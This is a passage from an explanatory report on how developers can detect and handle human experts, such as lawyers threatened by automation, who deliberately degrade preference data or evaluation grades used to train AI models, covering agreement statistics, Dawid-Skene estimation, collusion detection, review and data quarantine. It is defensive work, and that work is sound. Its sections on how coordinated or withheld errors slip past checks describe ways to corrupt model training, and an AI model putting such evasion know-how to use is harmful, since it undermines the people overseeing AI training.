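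Some incentive to lie remains, because the developer estimates the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The upper bound on what a labeler can gain by lying halves when she supplies four times as many comparisons. The developer also loses some accuracy by using the median, which can be far from the average in a small group. That error roughly halves with four times as many labelers, but it can still be large for a developer with only four specialists. These guarantees assume that preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the model can vary each feature independently. Both assumptions may fail for a language model that drafts contracts.

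A more basic problem with using this method on threatened workers is that it is designed to serve the labelers' real preferences. If a lawyer wants the model to draft badly, a strategyproof method gives her no reason to hide that wish and counts it as a legitimate preference. If she is in the minority, her preference won't determine the median, but if most of the lawyers want bad drafting, the median will reflect that.

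### Who gets which work

An annotator who can choose her tasks can concentrate her influence on one subject. Suppose 20 lawyers share 5,000 comparisons about contracts. If the developer allocates them at random, each lawyer gets about 250, or 5%. If lawyers pick from a list, one of them might take 3,000 and, by reversing her answers, make the data favour worse contracts. Random allocation prevents this and takes little effort, but the developer should randomise only among people who know the subject, because a lawyer who has never seen a hospital contract will make honest mistakes more often when judging one.

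Giving the same question to two annotators lets the developer compare their answers. At $9 per comparison, a second opinion on all 5,000 would add $45,000, while one on a random tenth would add $4,500. The smaller sample can still deter poor work if the annotators don't know which answers it includes. Rubrics warrant second opinions more often than comparisons do, because a mistake in a rubric affects many more drafts. When two lawyers disagree, the developer should look more closely rather than automatically penalize either, since both may be sincere.

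Two lawyers who have agreed on their answers, or who fear the same loss, provide less of a check. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) points out that no payment rule can make participants honest if they can all collude and pay one another. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of schemes in which people judge their peers, describes a partial remedy. The organiser divides reviewers into groups and lets each reviewer's judgements affect only people outside her group, so members of the same group can't trade favours. A developer could do the same with annotators who know each other.

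It can also mix in experts who do not compete with the system, such as retired lawyers, law teachers, or in-house lawyers who would use it themselves. If these experts supplied more than half of the answers, most answers would still favour the better draft even if everyone else reversed theirs. One neutral expert among several threatened ones may therefore not be enough.

Experts who don't compete with the model have drawbacks too. A retired lawyer's knowledge goes out of date, and someone who hopes to buy a cheaper service may rate the model too generously. The developer's own staff may also want it to do well. Selecting people who agree with the developer is a poor substitute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reports that OpenAI, when hiring annotators for InstructGPT, tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A lawyer might fail that test because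 they know more about contracts than the researchers. An applicant could also easily pass by answering honestly, then give deliberately poor answers once hired.

For evaluations, the developer should hide which work is the AI's. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives a simple example, in which three people compared 150 pairs of responses from a model before and after training, labelled only Response A and Response B. They were internal recruits, so hiding the source guarded against favouritism towards the trained model as well as hostility. Style may still reveal the source, as GDPval's graders could have noticed. The developer can standardise fonts and layout, but then it can't measure the model's skill at layout. Hiding the source does little to protect ordinary training comparisons, because both drafts usually come from a model and a hostile lawyer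 only needs to know which is worse to give bad feedback.

### Whether to conceal the purpose of the work

A developer could go further and not tell annotators that their answers will train a system to do their jobs. Annotators who don't know this have no reason to protect their jobs by answering badly. The objection is that they also can't refuse on those grounds, or ask for pay that reflects what they may lose. In the March 2026 experiment by Cullen and colleagues, people who understood what their survey data could be used for were more likely to turn down money for it. A developer that hid the purpose would therefore get data from some people who would not knowingly have sold it.

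Buyers rarely have to explain their plans, and AI companies have legitimate trade secrets, but a developer can say that it is training a contract-drafting model without naming the client or the product. One could also argue that $90 an hour is fair pay for the task whatever its purpose. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a lawyer whose few hundred comparisons hardly affect her future income, but much less so for one of four specialists or for an employee whose records will train her replacement.

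A better argument for concealment is that disclosure could harm the people who will rely on the model. If it leads some annotators to answer badly, a hospital may end up with a worse contract through no fault of its own. So far, however, the measured effect of disclosure has been more open refusals, which the developer can see and plan for. Concealment is also hard to maintain with domain experts, who can usually guess why someone is paying them to compare AI drafts. If they find out halfway through a project, they have a new grievance while they are still supplying data.

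Ethics review may not address the risk to annotators' income, because it often concentrates on privacy and direct harm. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* explains that its annotators only judged model outputs, supplied no personal data and faced minimal risk, so the researchers did not seek formal approval. That seems reasonable for a check on 150 pairs, but the same reasoning would overlook the risk to lawyers' income if it were applied to lawyers training a drafting model.

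A developer could tell annotators that honesty will maximise their reward without explaining how it scores answers. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one experiment, people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people making real donations gave 44%. With the intimidation method, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. But under peer prediction the claim may be false, because the best-paid answer depends on what others do, and Lehmann warns that people who discover this may stop trusting instructions. A developer with sound test questions can truthfully say that careful, honest answers give the best chance of a bonus.

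Keeping the test questions secret is easier to defend than hiding the purpose of the work, because annotators can agree in advance to hidden test questions, repeated pairs and unlabelled drafts. The developer can tell them about these checks and the kind of system they will be training without revealing which items are checks. The developer may have to pay more if it discloses this, and some experts will decline, but it will learn of their objections before they have supplied any data.

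## Detecting poor feedback with agreement statistics and test questions

A developer can't reread every answer its annotators give, so it has to look for numerical signs of bad ones. An auditor would usually start by measuring how often annotators agree, because that needs no answer key, then use test questions, and then fit statistical models that estimate every annotator's accuracy at once. These methods can find wrong or unusual answers, but they can't show why someone gave them.

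Suppose a group of lawyers compares pairs of contract drafts. The developer shuffles the order, so draft A is better in half the pairs. An honest lawyer picks the better draft in 90% of pairs. An equally skilled colleague flips a random fifth of her answers, so she is right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of pairs.

### How often two annotators agree

Two honest lawyers agree when both are right, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, and when both are wrong, which adds another 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of pairs. But two people tossing coins would agree on 50%, so the developer needs to allow for chance. Cohen's kappa, a widely used agreement statistic, does this:

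kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find chance agreement, the developer multiplies the two lawyers' shares of A answers together, does the same for B, and adds the results. For the honest lawyers, chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

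The lawyer who flips a fifth of her answers agrees with an honest colleague on 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 69% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.38. In general, random flips at rate e multiply kappa by 1 − 2e. They weaken a preference in the training data by the same factor.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Agreement with an honest lawyer | Kappa | Expected misses on 50 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
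| Honest | 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 5 |
| Flips a random fifth | 74% | 69% | 0.38 | 13 |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25 |
| Reverses every answer | 10% | 18% | −0.64 | 45 |

A low kappa between two lawyers doesn't show which of them is at fault, so the developer has to check who disagrees with several colleagues. The developer also needs many pairs that both lawyers have judged. With only 100, sampling error could put the honest lawyers' agreement between about 74% and 90%, and the flipper's between about 60% and 78%. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) complains that researchers rarely calculate such ranges.

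Kappa is for two people who labelled the same items. A developer needs Krippendorff's alpha if it has more than two annotators, if each of them labelled only some of the items, or if the labels form a scale, so that ratings of 7 and 8 should count as closer than 2 and 9. The formula is

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own labels. In the lawyers' case the two statistics are almost equal. But one person's poor feedback may barely change the alpha for a whole group. If one of 20 lawyers flips a fifth of her answers, alpha falls only from 0.64 to 0.61, because she belongs to 19 of the 190 pairs of lawyers. The developer should therefore also calculate each lawyer's average agreement with her colleagues.

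No single cut-off suits every project, because honest people often disagree about which output is better. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports 76% agreement among OpenAI's annotators, whom the company had screened for agreement, and 63% among Anthropic's. The flipper's 69% lies between these. If honest lawyers agreed on only 63% of pairs, a colleague who flipped a fifth of her answers would agree with them on 58%, a difference of five points instead of thirteen.

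### What test questions add

Test questions let the developer compare each annotator's answers with trusted ones instead of with her colleagues' answers. Out of 50 questions, an honest lawyer should miss five on average and a flipper 13, but either could miss more or fewer by chance. Reviewing anyone who misses ten or more would catch about 87% of such flippers, along with 2.5% of honest lawyers. In a group of 300 lawyers with one flipper, about seven honest people would be selected for review, so being selected can't justify an accusation.

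Ten test questions may be enough to support a bonus for careful work, but they are too few to detect this much flipping reliably. With a cut-off of three misses, the developer would flag only half of the flippers and would wrongly flag 7% of honest lawyers.

Mistakes in the answer key make honest annotators look worse. If the key is wrong on 10% of the questions, an honest lawyer who would otherwise miss five out of 50 can expect to be marked wrong on nine. Before questioning anyone, the developer should check whether several good annotators missed the same questions.

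One large advantage of test questions over agreement statistics is that they can reveal an error that everyone in the group shares, as long as people outside the group wrote the answer key.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Test questions for experts are expensive to write and cover only a small part of the data. But a developer can also estimate accuracy from the ordinary answers. With three lawyers it can do so by hand, provided that A and B are equally common and the lawyers' errors are independent. The kappa between two lawyers with accuracies a and b is then (2a − 1) × (2b − 1). Suppose two of the lawyers have a kappa of 0.64 with each other, and each has a kappa of 0.384 with the third, whose accuracy is c. Then

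(2c − 1)² = 0.384 × 0.384 / 0.64 = 0.23

This makes 2c − 1 equal to 0.48, so the third lawyer is right 74% of the time. However, the kappas would be the same if she were right 26% of the time and her colleagues 10%. To choose between the two solutions, the developer has to assume that most of its lawyers pick the better draft more often than not.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, published a more general method. They designed it for patient records, where doctors' notes may conflict and nobody knows the true answer. It works as follows:

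1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and draw up an error table for each annotator. The table gives the share of A and B answers she enters when the true label is A, and the same when it is B.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each label is for every item, so that answers from accurate annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

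Suppose four honest lawyers and one who reverses every answer compare the same drafts. Their majority picks the better draft 95.3% of the time. Measured against those majority labels, the honest lawyers seem to be right about 90% of the time and the reverser about 15%. If two honest lawyers choose A, the other two choose B, and the reverser enters B, the majority label is B. But the honest lawyers' answers cancel out, and the reverser's B is evidence for A, with odds of 85 to 15. Weighting the answers by estimated accuracy therefore changes the label to A.

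Across all pairs, the corrected labels are right 99.1% of the time, the same as a majority vote of five honest lawyers. If the developer instead deleted the reverser's answers and settled ties by tossing a coin, the labels would be right 97.2% of the time. Once the developer knows that she reverses everything, her answers are as informative as an honest lawyer's. They are also more useful than the answers of a colleague who flips a random fifth, because nobody can tell which of the colleague's answers to reverse.

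Each annotator's error rate on each label also matters. In an example by Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose the same label, but it has only an 11% chance of being correct because the label is rare and those two annotators often choose it wrongly.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) used the Dawid and Skene method on 10,461 preference comparisons by 227 people. Each person received a reliability score from 0 to 1. Guessing evenly between A, B and a tie would give a score of 0.33. The average was 0.65, and most people scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those below 0.4 had labelled very few items, so their low scores reflected too little data rather than bad faith.

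They then trained on the re-estimated labels, giving less weight to contested pairs. One model's win rate on a difficult chat test rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while another's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method classed 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, and they left the ties out of training. Some of those pairs may have been honest disagreements worth keeping.

The Dawid and Skene method doesn't allow for how difficult the items are. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which gives the probability of a correct answer as

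1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

A lawyer with an ability of 2 would be right on 98% of pairs with an easiness of 2, but on only 73% of pairs with an easiness of 0.5. If a developer sends its best lawyer the hardest contracts and ignores difficulty when judging her accuracy, she may look just like the flipper.

### Telling saboteurs from guessers

Researchers call annotators who answer at random spammers and those who give wrong answers on purpose adversaries, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, devised a score for finding spammers. For two labels it is

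(share of true A's labelled A + share of true B's labelled B − 1)²

An honest lawyer scores 0.8² = 0.64, the flipper scores 0.23, and a guesser scores 0. A lawyer who reverses every answer also scores 0.64, because her answers are as informative as the honest lawyer's. The developer can distinguish her only by the unsquared figure, which is −0.8.

Most tests of whether these methods withstand adversaries are simulations. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), two of the twelve simulated annotators were adversarial. With five answers per item, the Dawid and Skene method recovered 94.4% of the true labels, and majority voting recovered 87.3%. When mediocre annotators replaced the two adversaries, the method's advantage over majority voting shrank from about seven percentage points to between 3.0 and 3.5, so about half of the original advantage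 came from handling adversarial answers better.

*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) reports that two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until about 35% of the simulated workers were adversaries, although their results became more erratic. A vote weighted by each worker's estimated quality did worse than a plain majority vote once about 30% of the workers were adversaries.

The word "adversarial" is sometimes misleading. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) uses it for a test in which some annotators' labels were random whenever there were more than two options, so those annotators were guessing. The Dawid and Skene method did better when there were few such annotators, and models that also account for item difficulty did better when there were many.

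Adversaries who work together are harder to handle. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated 60 annotators, some of whom gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and answered like honest annotators on the rest. The Dawid and Skene method stayed accurate until about 20% of annotators were adversaries, after which it was the least accurate of the methods compared. It assumes that annotators' errors are independent, but the adversaries' errors were coordinated.

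Traganitis and Giannakis designed an alternative based on how often each pair of annotators agrees. Independent honest people produce a recognisable pattern of agreement, and the method splits annotators into those who fit the pattern and those who don't. To decide which group is honest, the developer either assumes that honest people are the majority or names one annotator it trusts. Naming a trusted annotator could work even if most of the others were hostile. The retired lawyer or law teacher whom a developer brings in as a neutral expert could therefore help identify the honest group as well as supply answers.

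When 30% of the annotators colluded but falsified only a small share of the items, this method put everyone in one group and detected nothing. With two possible labels, it also needs at least five honest annotators, so it can't help a developer that relies on four specialists. The method in Kleindessner and Awasthi's *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* still works when almost half of the workers collude perfectly, but it assumes that each honest worker's error rate is the same on every task.

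Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, used real data to test penalties for disagreement. In the simpler of their two versions, when people disagree on an item, each answer carries one penalty point, split equally among those who gave it. If four lawyers choose A and one chooses B, the four get a quarter of a point each and the fifth gets a whole point. The developer averages each lawyer's penalties and examines the lawyers with the highest averages.

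Jagabathula and colleagues applied a stricter version to five public data sets and removed up to ten workers from each. The accuracy of six ways of combining the remaining answers rose by 9.8% on average. That average overstates the benefit, partly because one of the six, which suits data with equal workloads and did badly on these data sets, improved by 30.2%. Majority voting improved by only 3.7%, and a method like Dawid and Skene's by 3.4%. The reported gains also come from whichever number of removals, between one and ten, gave the best result, and a developer without the true answers couldn't know which number that was.

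Many of the workers Jagabathula and colleagues removed had given nearly every item the same label or had answered without regard to the truth. Others were accurate on one label but not the other, which the researchers thought might reflect sincere differences of opinion, such as over whether a tweet sounds positive. They also proved that sophisticated adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from an equal number of honest workers, even if the honest workers never make mistakes. A developer can then only guess which group is honest, unless it has information beyond the labels.

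None of this research shows how often real annotators sabotage data. Passonneau and Carpenter found no evidence of adversarial labelling in any data set they had collected. But their annotators were labelling the meanings of words in sentences, and had no obvious reason to fear for their jobs.

### Where agreement misleads

All of these methods work poorly when a group makes the same errors. Suppose two lawyers reverse the same fifth of their answers and a third is honest. The two still agree with each other on 82% of pairs, and each agrees with the honest lawyer on 69%, the same figures as for two honest lawyers and one flipper. The three-lawyer calculation would therefore give the colluders an accuracy of 90% and the honest lawyer 74%. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) describes a reliable annotator in models of this type as "one who agrees with the consensus."

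Annotators can also share errors without planning to, for example because they all misread the same instruction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain from shared working conditions could bias many annotators in the same direction. If it does, each extra answer will add less information than the developer expects. For groups of n people whose answers have a correlation of ρ, the developer has to divide the number of annotators by

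1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 provide only as much information as about 48 independent people (1,000 divided by 20.9). Nobody has measured this correlation among annotators who compare AI outputs, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the bias as a hypothesis.

Subjective tasks cause a different problem, because the Dawid and Skene method assumes every item has one true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applies it to people's judgements of whether chatbot conversations are safe. According to the resulting error tables, annotators recognised a safe conversation only 50–61% of the time, barely better than guessing. They may have been careful but had different ideas of what is safe. If experienced lawyers disagree about whether to insist on the exemption for data leaks, the method will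 likewise assign high error rates to those in the minority.

Kappa is also hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose lawyers mark clauses as sound or unsound, and 95% are sound. Two honest lawyers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of clauses, but they would agree on 76% by chance, so their kappa is only 0.25, compared with 0.64 if half the clauses were sound. A colleague who marks everything sound without reading it is right 95% of the time and agrees with an honest lawyer on 86% of clauses. Her poor work shows up as a kappa of 0, but the honest lawyers' kappa also looks poor.

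*DialToM* (2026), a test of how well AI models can forecast the course of a conversation, uses Gwet's AC1 to avoid this, because it estimates chance agreement differently. The honest lawyers score 0.76 on it, but the colleague who reads nothing scores 0.84 when paired with an honest lawyer. A better safeguard is to make half of the test questions unsound clauses, because she would then miss 25 out of 50.

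If only one expert has labelled each item, the developer can't calculate agreement. It can pay for second opinions on a sample, but in a narrow specialty the only person able to give one may be the expert's friend or competitor. Using the most senior expert's answers as the answer key doesn't solve the problem either, because experts who correctly disagree with her will be marked wrong.

### Checks that do not rely on agreement

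A developer can show the same worker some pairs twice, as Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed. An honest lawyer will repeat her answer on 82% of these pairs if she makes fresh mistakes each time, and on all of them if her mistakes come from fixed beliefs. The colleague who flips a random fifth of her answers will repeat hers on 62% of the pairs in the first case and 68% in the second.

These figures suit comparisons between contract drafts where one is clearly better, but honest people contradict themselves far more on vaguer questions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two public data sets in which people had scored similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one data set and 36% in the other. One person scored the same AI reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a request for help overriding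 a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0.

Nothing suggests that these people wanted to spoil the data. Ghafouri and colleagues think many of them had no settled opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever caught their attention. Even annotators who passed attention checks gave contradictory answers, and people's backgrounds and politics explained little of the difference between them. A developer should therefore compare an annotator's consistency with her colleagues' on the same kind of question, rather than expect her to be perfectly consistent. An annotator can also be consistently wrong, for example if she reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "kind".

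Timing can provide evidence that a single set of answers can't. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for sudden changes in annotators' answers around events such as a new rubric or a change in the contractor's policies. A developer could do the same after news of layoffs in the annotators' profession. Suppose 40 lawyers, who normally get 10% of test questions wrong, each answer 25 in the month before the news and another 25 in the month after. If ten of them start flipping a fifth of their answers, the group's wrong answers should rise from about 100 to 140, which chance alone would rarely produce. The same data would be weak evidence about any one lawyer, because even one who flipped answers would be expected to go only from 2.5 wrong answers to 6.5.

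Such a rise wouldn't show that anyone was flipping answers on purpose. The lawyers might be distracted by worry, rushing to earn more before the work ends, or working on harder contracts. The best lawyers might also have left. The developer can rule out some of these explanations by looking only at lawyers who stayed, using equally difficult questions, and comparing the lawyers with annotators whose profession wasn't in the news. It should also look at narrow topics separately.

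AI graders can check every answer cheaply, but they have their own biases. Suppose a grader identifies the better draft 85% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 30% of the time when the better draft is the clumsier one. If 40% of an honest lawyer's pairs were of the second kind, she would agree with the grader on 60% of all her pairs. The flipper would agree with it on 67% if she had only ordinary pairs, so a developer that relied on the grader would investigate the honest lawyer instead.

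It could use several AI graders and estimate an error table for each. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends the Dawid and Skene method when models labelling the same items may each have systematic biases. This helps if the models make different mistakes. If they all favour polished drafts, perhaps because they learned from similar text, their agreement will make the wrong grades look more reliable. Trusted lawyers should therefore check a sample of the cases where the graders agree, as well as those where they don't.

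Real-world outcomes are the most independent evidence. For example, a later biopsy may confirm or contradict a physician's diagnosis. If a lawyer marks down the exemption for data leaks because she believes suppliers never sign it, the developer could check signed contracts between hospitals and software suppliers. If most contain the exemption, her belief is probably wrong, even if she holds it sincerely. If almost none do, the developer may need to correct its answer key. This evidence is slow to collect, and it is incomplete because signed contracts leave out failed negotiations.

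Signed contracts may also be the only one of these sources that can reveal withheld knowledge. A lawyer who leaves out her fallback wording enters no wrong labels, so she can still agree with her colleagues, pass every test question and give the same answers when asked again. But if fallback clauses appear regularly in signed contracts and almost never in the training data, the developer can tell that something is missing, though not whether the lawyers withheld it or nobody asked them for it.

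## Deciding what to do about a suspected worker and the data

Once a check has flagged an annotator, the developer can stop using her data even if the evidence is fairly weak, because it can put the data back later, but an accusation against her is much harder to take back.

### The chance that a flag is right

Suppose 10 of a developer's 1,000 annotators deliberately degrade their data, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It will flag 9 saboteurs and about 50 other people, who may have been careless or unlucky but meant no harm. Only about 15% of its flags will be correct, so a developer that dismissed everyone flagged would lose five or six innocent people for each saboteur.

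The result depends heavily on how common deliberate degradation is, which nobody has measured.

| Saboteurs among 1,000 annotators | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | About 48 | 49% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates but its mistakes are independent, it will flag about eight of the nine saboteurs again and only two or three of the 50 others. About three-quarters of the people flagged twice will then be saboteurs. But if 20 of the 50 failed because they sincerely disagree with the answer key, they will probably fail any other check based on that key, and only 27% of the people flagged twice will be saboteurs. Repeating a check also adds false flags. If these are random, a monthly check will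 flag nearly half of all honest annotators at least once in a year.

Dismissing all 59 people would barely improve the model. If 1% of answers are reversed, an 80% preference for the better draft appears in the data as 79.4%, and removing nine of the ten saboteurs raises it to 79.9%. A developer with only four specialists in a field has more reason to act fast, because one of them can do real damage, but it should act on the data before acting against the worker.

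### Reviewing the work

A flag justifies a review, which should start with the task rather than the person. In 2025 AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey recruited people through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented. Even if the true rates were half as high, many flagged workers would have an ordinary excuse, such as too little time or training.

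| Possible explanation | What the reviewer would expect to find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Colleagues make the same mistake on the same items | Rewrite the instructions and redo those items |
| Time pressure | More errors on long documents and close to the time limit | Allow more time and pay for it |
| Language | Errors mainly in her second language, or in contracts from a foreign legal system | Give her different documents |
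| Honest disagreement | She repeats her answer when asked again, and other experts find her reasons respectable | Keep the answer and record the disagreement |

A motive is only weak evidence against her. In the same survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. Suppose every saboteur in the example believes this, as do 36% of the innocent annotators. The flagged people with this belief would then include 9 saboteurs and about 18 others, so the flag would still be wrong for about two in three of them.

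Next, experts who don't know the worker and don't compete with the system should re-rate a sample of her answers. The developer should mix in answers from her colleagues and hide everyone's names and original choices, or the experts may look harder for faults in her work. Suppose, as before, that honest lawyers are right on 90% of pairs and a colleague who flips a random fifth of her answers is right on 74%. Two outside experts who are as accurate as the honest lawyers re-rate 100 pairs and agree with each other on about 82. On those 82 pairs, an honest lawyer would differ from the experts about 9 times and the flipper about 22 times. The 18 or so pairs on which the experts disagree shouldn't count against anyone.

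The reviewer can then see whether the worker's errors are concentrated where she has a stake. Say a lawyer earns her living from hospital contracts but also rates leases, which she never drafts. The experts overturn 30% of her answers on contracts and 10% on leases, a gap of 20 points. For lawyers who earn nothing from hospital contracts, the figures are 15% and 10%, so the difficulty of contracts explains only 5 of the 20 points. The other 15 could be deliberate. However, she may also know more about hospital contracts than the experts do, and sincere specialists often disagree with outsiders about their specialty.

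Her earlier work is better evidence of what she knew. If all her own demonstrations in March exempted data leaks from the supplier's limit, and from April she consistently chose drafts without the exemption, she almost certainly knew about the exemption. But she might have been rushing or have changed her mind.

Someone should also ask the worker about her ratings. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes an internal document for people who review the work of OpenAI's contractors. It warns them that AI detectors are unreliable and tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They must not tell a worker why they suspect AI use, since that would help her hide it. This secrecy makes the check harder to evade, but the worker may be the only person who knows that, say, the instructions changed halfway through a batch. A developer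 can ask her to explain her choices on a dozen re-rated pairs, including some she got right, without revealing any test questions. A fluent explanation doesn't clear her, though, because most people in Wu's experiment failed to notice that they were defending an answer they had rejected.

Many reviews will leave it unclear whether the worker gave poor feedback deliberately. The developer can then pay her for the work she has done and, without accusing her of bad faith, move her to tasks in which she has no stake or which a colleague also rates.

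### What unexplained removals cost

Annotators already complain that companies remove them or refuse to pay them without giving reasons. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who compared AI answers for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, for about five hours a day over three days. The worker expected $20 to $30, but Outlier sent an email alleging a breach of policy and suspended the account. The worker was not paid and got no proper answer to questions about it. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions.

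A client called AI Insights posted more than 70,000 small tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and then rejected workers' answers in bulk without explanation, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The platform's rules let AI Insights keep the work without paying for it. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work* reports that at least dozens of people suddenly lost access to the same platform, and that some of them also lost access to money they had already earned.

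These accounts show that a worker can do little about a mistaken decision against her if she doesn't know what she is supposed to have done, though they don't establish that the work was good or that anyone suspected sabotage. Losing the work can be serious for her. Workers in the American survey earned a median of $15 an hour, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The developer loses too, because a wrongly dismissed expert takes her knowledge with her and her colleagues have a new grievance.

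### Quarantining the data and retraining

During the review, the developer should keep the suspect data out of new training runs without deleting it. It can do this without proving intent. The suspect data includes any rubrics and answer keys the worker wrote, which the developer should check first because each one affects many scores.

Suppose the lawyer is one of four specialists and supplied 1,250 of the 5,000 comparisons about contracts. The developer can use the blind sample to estimate how many of hers are wrong. If her error rate is close to her colleagues', the developer can release the data. If it is much higher, having another lawyer redo all 1,250 at $9 each would cost $11,250, which may be cheap for a field with so few experts. The developer shouldn't simply reverse her answers, because Yeh and Li found that reversing suspicious answers in one data set did far more harm than leaving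 them alone.

The developer can test whether her data has already affected a model by training three versions of it. One uses all the data, one leaves out her answers, and one leaves out the same number of answers by a colleague nobody suspects. The third is needed because removing anyone's data can change a model. Suppose each version writes 100 test contracts, and the exemption appears in 61 drafts from the full version, 78 from the version without her answers and 60 from the version without her colleague's. In that case, her data has probably made the model worse. Training is partly random, so the developer should repeat the comparison if it can afford to. With RLHF, it can save money by comparing reward models first. Training methods that tolerate errors can limit the damage in the meantime, but nothing done to the data can recover knowledge she withheld.

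### Publishing a range for an evaluation score

Suspect grades create a different problem, because other people may already be relying on the score. Suppose a model passed 120 of the 200 tasks in a legal test, or 60%. One suspected grader marked 40 of the tasks alone, passing 10 and failing 30. If all her failing grades were unfair, the model should have passed 150 tasks, or 75%. If all her passing grades were too generous, it should have passed 110, or 55%. The developer can publish a range of 55–75% without knowing her motives.

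Regrading half of her tasks narrows the range to 62–72%. Two independent lawyers regrade 15 tasks that she marked as fails and 5 that she marked as passes. They change eight of the fails to passes and leave the other grades unchanged, which brings the total number of passes to 128. Her other 20 grades remain uncertain, so the total could be as low as 123 or as high as 143. The 62–72% range covers only the doubt about her grades, and sampling error on a test of 200 tasks adds about seven points either way.

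Leaving out all 40 of her tasks would give a single figure, 110 out of 160, or 69%. But that figure could be misleading if her tasks were harder than the other graders'.

People should use different ends of the range for different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to let the model draft contracts unsupervised should plan for the low end, 62%. If the test instead measured a dangerous ability, and the developer had promised to add safeguards at a score of 70%, the developer should add them, because the true score may be above 70%.

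### Strikes, slowdowns and sabotage in US law

American labour law treats employees who openly refuse to work much better than those who stay and secretly work badly. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay or conditions. They don't need a union to be protected, according to *The Right to Strike* by the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act. In 1962, for instance, the Supreme Court upheld the rights of workers who had walked out because their workplace was too cold. An employer can't dismiss people for a lawful strike over pay, although it can sometimes replace them.

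In a slowdown, employees stay at work and draw their pay but do less. *Partial Strikes and National Labor Policy*, a law review article, notes that Congress included "any concerted slowdown" in its definition of a strike. However, the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *The NLRB Confirms that Intermittent Strikes in Furtherance of the Same Goal* gives slowdowns as an example of unprotected strikes, so an employer may punish people for taking part. Slowdowns aren't necessarily illegal, though. In a 1976 case about workers who jointly refused overtime, the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may not regulate peaceful pressure of this kind.

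The law is harsher on workers who attack the employer's product. In 1949, technicians in a contract dispute with a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out 5,000 leaflets that attacked the quality of its broadcasts but didn't mention the dispute. The station dismissed ten men, and the NLRB refused to reinstate nine of them, calling their tactics "hardly less 'indefensible' than acts of physical sabotage." The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1953 in the Jefferson Standard case. The Court also quoted an earlier ruling that an employee can't continue in a job and "openly or secretly refuse to do his work."

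By that reasoning, an employee who enters false preferences while being paid would almost certainly have no protection, even if colleagues joined her. The case also shows that employers take a risk when they fire someone who wasn't involved. The NLRB ordered the station to take back the tenth man, with back pay, because he had neither sponsored nor distributed the leaflet.

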